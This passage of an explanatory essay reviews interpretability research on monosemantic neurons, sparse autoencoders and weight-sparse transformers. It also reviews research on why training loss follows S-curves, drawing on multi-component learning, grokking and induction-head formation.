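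Whether negative initial biases raised or lowered the loss depended mostly on the number of neurons. With more neurons than the 512 features, networks that started with negative biases had slightly lower losses than those that started near zero. With 256 to 512 neurons, their losses were slightly higher. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively believed that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. Extra neurons require more computation, so they tried to reduce the computation in wide layers by removing connections at random before training. Even modest sparsity of this kind raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers achieved lower losses with the same amount of computation.

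A commenter asked whether language models ever have more neurons than features, since natural language probably has far more features than a transformer's MLP layers have neurons. Jermyn agreed that features probably outnumber neurons in real networks, but thought networks might still have more neurons than *important* features if some form of sparsity sufficiently reduced the compute each neuron needs. He also reported that, in early results, removing the smallest weights during training and letting others grow in their place worked better than fixed random connections.

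### From training to sparse autoencoders

Within a month, researchers were using a network almost identical to Jermyn's decoder, the sparse autoencoder, for a different purpose. Both networks pass their input through a wide layer of neurons with biases and a ReLU, then through a linear output layer. The main difference is that the decoder learns from the true features, which nobody has for a language model, while the autoencoder needs only its own input, which it learns to reproduce while an L1 penalty keeps most of its neurons inactive.

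In December 2022, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture tested this in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Their toy data had twice as many features as dimensions. They were slightly surprised to find that the autoencoder's output weights matched the true feature directions. The match held across an almost tenfold range of penalties, and even when the autoencoder had several times as many neurons as there were features.

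Sharkey and his coauthors got unclear results when they trained autoencoders on a small language model, and Sharkey later said that these autoencoders were probably undertrained. They also worried that extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models themselves, and wrote that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive". So at the end of 2022 the approach in Jermyn's paper was still a serious alternative to autoencoders.

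Autoencoders soon worked better. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues applied them successfully in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), which Sharkey supervised. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues also used them successfully, breaking down the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into as many as 131,072 features. Jermyn, by then on the team, scored a random sample of the features by hand.

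Bricken and colleagues also explained why they had given up on training monosemantic models. One of them, Brian Chen, had trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Chen found a small example that shows why. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its data contain four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each determine the next word.

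If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words. Its average cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. With squared error, which Jermyn's toy networks used, both arrangements have a loss of exactly 0.5.

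The equal losses of November 2022 may therefore have depended on the choice of loss function. Bricken and colleagues added that later work on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to the original task. However, the one-neuron example also depends on a shortage of neurons. With a neuron for each feature, the model could predict every word with certainty and would gain nothing by mixing features. So the example is a strong argument against monosemantic language models only if language models have too few neurons, a question Jermyn and the commenter had discussed.

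### Sparse weights

OpenAI researchers returned to the training approach three years later, but they restricted the connections between neurons instead of trying to control when neurons fire. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This is closer to the method Jermyn had described in the comments than to the fixed random connections that had failed, because training determines which connections remain.

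For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. One model, for example, needs only nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, then carries the answer to the end of the string.

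Only some of the components in this circuit had a single meaning across all the training data. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions. Making the models wider without adding nonzero weights improved both performance and interpretability, which agrees with Jermyn's finding that extra neurons help. He had hoped that sparse connections would let models have those neurons without much more computation, but the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models.

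Even in these models, most of the nonzero weights are hard to explain individually. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. About 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models passed. In the fairest comparison, between two other models with the same architecture and training data, 9.6 percent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the dense one.

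### Back to individual neurons in 2026

Jermyn and Bricken's team had both assumed that ordinary training leaves language models with many unreadable neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He examines neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treats positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90 percent have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Bricken and colleagues had given the median neuron in their small transformer an interpretability score of 0 out of 14.

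Cammarata's most direct support for the 2022 hope comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In the original version, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. With the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 percent were interpretable after architectural changes that researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Cammarata finds that when neurons are scarce, each represents a broader concept rather than several unrelated ones. A single neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network has a neuron for each kind. Jermyn's networks could not do this because their features were independent random numbers, with no broader concept to combine them under. His toy data may therefore have made a shortage of neurons look worse for interpretability than it is.

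The 90 percent figure uses a much looser standard than Jermyn's 0.999. A neuron that responds mainly to one thing can also respond more weakly to related things, and Cammarata says the share depends on what counts as one thing. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports firmer tests. In a larger Qwen model, setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Using short descriptions of the neurons, passages where a neuron fired could be told apart from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

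The sparsity result came from one model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token, or piece of text, fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction of a large model would therefore still require interpreting a great many neurons, even if each stood for one feature.

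Anthropic published its own reassessment, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), in November 2026. It looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for two things related only by name, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it promotes the word "John". Jermyn's score, which considers only what activates a neuron, would count it as polysemantic. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. Rarely contributing two unrelated concepts at once is a weaker property than the one Jermyn was trying to produce, because it allows a neuron to have different meanings in different contexts.

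Readable neurons were also useful without special training. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that selected neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers compress features in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that a method for splitting a model's weights into simple parts finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Jermyn's toy network has the same structure, with many features compressed into a small input and a wide layer of neurons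 to separate them. If Linsefors is right, the case with more neurons than features may be more realistic than even Jermyn expected, at least if "features" means the operations a layer performs and not every property of language a person could name.

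## 30 November 2022: why learning can stall and then speed up suddenly

The first two posts compare networks at the end of training. "Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves", which Jermyn wrote with Shlegeris, is about what happens during training. In many training runs the loss follows an S-curve: it stays on a plateau for a long time, drops quickly and then levels off. Jermyn and Shlegeris argue that at least some S-curves come from tasks that a network does well only if several of its parts are right at once. While the other parts are wrong, improving one part barely reduces the loss, so the training signal for that part is weak. As each part improves, the signal for the others gets stronger and learning accelerates.

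A task with only one part has no such delay. Suppose training has to find a number a, the current guess is x, and the loss is ½(a − x)². Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes x at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. With very small steps, dx/dt = a − x, so the error shrinks exponentially from the start. The same is true of a vector, because its loss is a sum of separate terms for each entry.

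### Two vectors that depend on each other

The simplest case with two parts is a rank-1 matrix, the outer product of two vectors a and b. The model has to reproduce it as the outer product of two vectors of its own, x and y, and its loss is

L = ½ Σᵢⱼ (aᵢbⱼ − xᵢyⱼ)²

Nanda found the post's algebra dense and restated it in a comment. Multiplied out, the loss is

L = ½|a|²|b|² − (a · x)(b · y) + ½|x|²|y|²

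and gradient descent changes x at the rate

dx/dt = (b · y) a − |y|² x

The equation for y is the same with the roles swapped. The first term, the signal, pushes x towards a with strength b · y, which depends on how well y already matches b. The second term is a decay that shrinks x in every direction.

In 100 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the signal is weak at first and the decay dominates. Training then goes through four stages:

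1. Both vectors shrink, and the loss falls as the wrong initial guess disappears.
2. The loss levels off near ½|a|²|b|², which is what a model that outputs only zeros would get. The correct parts of x and y are growing, but they are still too small to matter.
3. Each correct part strengthens the signal for the other. Both grow exponentially, and the loss drops.
4. The product approaches the target and learning slows down.

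The plateau is near a saddle point, where x and y are both zero. The gradient is zero there, although the loss is lower in some directions nearby.

Jermyn and Shlegeris describe the early decay as approximately exponential, which holds only if the other vector's length stays fixed. If both vectors have length r and shrink together, then dr/dt = −r³, and r eventually falls only as fast as 1/√t. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on whether the decay is exponential.

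One commenter suggested removing the decay term from the loss so that the vectors would move in the correct direction from the start. Jermyn replied that the model would then keep its wrong initial guess while also learning the right answer.

### How much delay each part adds

An example that is not in the post shows how large the effect can be. Suppose c equal numbers must multiply to 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Each number z grows at the rate zᶜ⁻¹(1 − zᶜ). If z starts at 0.1, the initial rate is 0.9 for a single number but only about 0.001 for four. The table gives the time until the product reaches 0.5.

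| Numbers to multiply | Time if each number starts at 0.1 | Time if the product starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 49.7 | 1.15 |

When four numbers each start at 0.1, their product takes about 45 of the 50 units of time to grow from 0.0001 to 0.01. The loss falls by only 2 percent in that time.

Jermyn and Shlegeris conclude that more components mean a longer plateau. The middle column is consistent with this, but the last column shows that most of the delay comes from how small the product is at the start.

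The mathematics was partly known. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had solved very similar equations for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLU or other nonlinearity. They split the target matrix into independent patterns, each with a strength s. For suitable starting weights, a network with two weight matrices learns each pattern separately. The strength u that it has learned so far follows

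τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong patterns first.

Saxe and colleagues also found that depth need not cause long delays. They trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. All started with the same product of weights, 0.001, and each depth used its own best learning rate. As depth increased, the training time leveled off. So the post's rule about the number of components holds when each component starts out equally wrong, but not in general.

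### Matrices of higher rank

Jermyn and Shlegeris then looked at targets of higher rank, which are sums of several outer products. The model had one pair of vectors for each outer product in the target. With 100-dimensional vectors, rank 2 gave the same kind of S-curve as rank 1, and rank 10 gave a longer plateau. At rank 100, the highest possible, the plateau disappeared. The loss fell exponentially at first, then more slowly, as a power law.

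Their explanation is that with k targets, each learned vector has about k chances to start near one of them. At full rank, the random starting vectors span the same space as the targets, so every part has a useful signal from the beginning. The model also learns different vectors at different speeds, which makes the drop more gradual. The learned vectors don't have to end up parallel to the true ones, because many sets of vectors produce the same matrix.

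This explains the result at rank 100 better than the one at rank 10. The plateau was longer at rank 10 than at rank 1, but it should have been shorter if more targets always meant a better start. The smearing may be the reason, since the loss stays high until the model has learned most of the vectors. The post doesn't separate the two effects. Jermyn and Shlegeris later corrected a plotting error in this part that had given the wrong scale for the alignment between learned and true vectors. The correction didn't change the pattern.

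Jermyn and Shlegeris's last example, an attention head with four matrices, is closer to a real network. The query and key matrices determine which positions in a text the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. They left out the softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, and used a loss they called "totally artificial", the squared distance between the learned head and a target head. This loss is low only if all four matrices are right.

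In this example, the signal for one half of the head is multiplied by the overlap between the other half and its target. That overlap may be negative at first, which makes the signal point the wrong way. But flipping the signs of both halves leaves the head unchanged, so there are many correct solutions, and one of them is probably nearby. With rank-2 matrices, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly, as expected.

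### Tests in the comments

Nanda asked whether the results would survive more realistic training. Jermyn and Lawrence Chan, another interpretability researcher, ran several quick tests in reply:

- **Weight decay** on all the weights adds another decay term to the equations. Chan found that it extended the early exponential phase.
- **Cross-entropy** gave two plateaus at rank 2. At rank 10, Jermyn had trouble getting the model to reach zero loss. At full rank the results were the same as before.
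- **The Adam optimizer**, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, mostly gave the same curves. But at rank 100 the plateau came back in every run that Jermyn tried.

The last result limits the claim about rank. Researchers usually train language models with the Adam optimizer or a similar one, so a high rank may not prevent plateaus in those models.

Chan also asked about bumps in the plots, where a learned vector's alignment with the truth rose, dipped and rose again. Jermyn guessed that two vectors sometimes grow towards the same target until one has to turn towards a different target. Two vectors did this in a rank-4 example, and the bumps never appeared at rank 1. Chan had seen similar bumps in other toy tasks, including one where it was unclear what the vectors would be competing for.

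The Adam optimizer produced more bumps. Jermyn suggested that the same competition might explain the plateau at rank 100. Chan warned against reading too much into single runs, since the number of bumps probably varies with the random starting point. Jermyn had seen the difference across several starting points but had not measured it systematically.

### Grokking

Nanda wrote that the post explained much of what happened in his own work on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). Trained on 30 percent of all possible pairs, it soon got every training example right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed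 low until about 10,000 passes through the data.

They worked out that the trained network turns the numbers into angles and adds them by rotation, using five frequencies. This let them measure how well the network would do with those frequencies alone. That performance began to improve long before accuracy on new pairs. The rotation mechanism formed between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, and the sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized solution.

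So the multi-component account covers only part of grokking. It can explain why the rotation mechanism forms slowly at first and then faster, but not why a memorized solution hides it. When Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough data, there was no lasting gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on new ones, but both still dropped sharply. Jermyn and Shlegeris were trying to explain that sharp drop.

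In an appendix they call speculative, Nanda and colleagues make nearly the same argument about *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", an induction head predicts "B". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about the previous token to each position. In a test with random tokens, the earlier head was useless on its own because the previous token gave no information about the next one, but the network still learned both heads. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a head that spreads its attention over all earlier tokens already carries a little information about the previous one, that a rough induction head can use this information, and that the two heads can then improve together.

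### Fixing one part at a time

If several parts slow each other's learning, supplying some of them in finished form should shorten or remove the plateau. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, first by extending Jermyn and Shlegeris's model to three vectors. The loss still had a plateau when they fixed one vector at its correct value, but it fell exponentially when they fixed two.

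They then trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences, each containing two labeled images and a third to label. The third image came from the same class as one of the first two. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to look up the answer in the sequence. For a long time it only guessed between the two labels, with 50 percent accuracy. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent.

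To find the parts responsible, Singh and colleagues retrained the network with only one active head in the second layer, and forced some of its computations to be perfect from the start:

| Computation supplied | Result |
|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token | Plateau and drop, much as before |
| Everything the first layer does | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000 |
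| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a fast drop |
| The first layer and the copying | A nearly exponential fall |
| Everything except the copying | A smooth exponential fall |

They concluded that three parts interact: the first layer, the matching of the new image to an earlier one, and the copying of the label. Earlier researchers had mostly overlooked copying because it seemed easy. More image classes slowed the matching, more possible labels slowed the copying, and either change delayed the drop. These results are the best evidence for the post's claim in a working network, though the network was small and its task artificial.

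Others have applied the claim to language models without such a test. Singular learning theory relates learning to the shape of the loss landscape, particularly to how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used it to study stages in the training of small transformers. In an online discussion of this work, a commenter argued that the multi-component view explains the stages more simply. For example, a model of about 3 million parameters learned common phrases of two to four tokens only once it had begun to use positional information. Heads resembling induction heads appeared at the same time as a head that attends to the previous token.

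That is a plausible reading of published results, but it does not show that one part was holding back another. The commenter also doubted that such stages would help much with the behaviors that matter most, because networks might learn those through a huge number of tiny transitions that average out.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) show how this averaging could work. Their network has to learn five skills, some of which come up much more often than others. Each skill is to tell whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. In their simplified model, the strength of each skill is a product of two parameters, so each skill has its own S-curve. After they fitted one constant to the first skill, the model predicted when a real two-layer network would learn the other four. When there are many skills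 and their frequencies follow a power law, the total loss also falls smoothly as a power law. Elhage and colleagues had suspected something similar when they saw sudden drops in the loss of their toy models.

However, Nam and colleagues built the skills into their model, while a real network has to discover which bits matter. Their model replaces that search with a fitted constant, so the result is better evidence for the timing of the S-curves than for any account of what happens during the plateau.

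### Delays with other causes

Jermyn and Shlegeris ended their post by asking whether any S-curves come from something other than multi-component tasks. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a likely candidate. They trained a network on two independent tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

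They reproduced it in a model where each skill is a position along one direction in weight space, with no product of parts. The optimizer causes the effect. Some optimizers use only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so the task with the larger gradient determines nearly every step until the network has learned it. Ordinary gradient descent adds the two gradients and has no such effect, and Adam falls in between. But the total loss keeps falling before the network learns the rarer skill, so competition explains a late start for one skill better than it explains a plateau in the total loss.

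*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) contradicts the post more directly. In its theory, a circuit forms only when all its parts happen to line up at the same time, and progress on some of them does not accumulate. This is exactly true of tasks designed so that an incomplete set of parts gives no information about the answer. But in the networks Nanda and colleagues studied, the measure based on the five frequencies improved gradually before the jump. The two theories may therefore apply to different tasks, depending on whether a half-finished circuit affects the loss.

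Other transformers also make gradual progress during plateaus. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighboring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17. It quickly learned to copy the first number, the easy part of the task, but otherwise mostly repeated itself. Its attention was already shifting towards the right positions while the loss barely moved. Multiplying the attention to those positions by ten from the start made the network learn faster, and reducing it made the plateau last longer.

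Gopalani and Hu then supplied finished parts, much as Singh and colleagues had. There was no significant plateau when they supplied the correct attention pattern, but the plateau remained when they supplied a finished MLP layer or finished embeddings. Attention is therefore the bottleneck, whereas the parts are equally important in the example with equal numbers. This still fits the post, because attention scores depend on a product of query and key matrices that have to be right together. But Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

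Later theory has begun to fill this gap for particular tasks. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found that the time until attention settles on the few relevant positions follows power laws that depend on the task, the architecture and the optimizer. Repetition in the data can greatly shorten that time. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a simplified transformer whose training still shows the plateau and the sudden drop. Its minimal form has five parameters, of which one controls attention to the previous position, one controls matching, and three weight the results.

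It is less clear how much of this applies to large networks. In the general picture behind these models, training moves from one saddle point to the next and slows down near each. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) finds this picture most useful early in training and in simple settings. In larger networks, these transitions mix with noise and with effects that involve very many weights at once, and some researchers attribute grokking to such collective effects rather than to a few parts forming.
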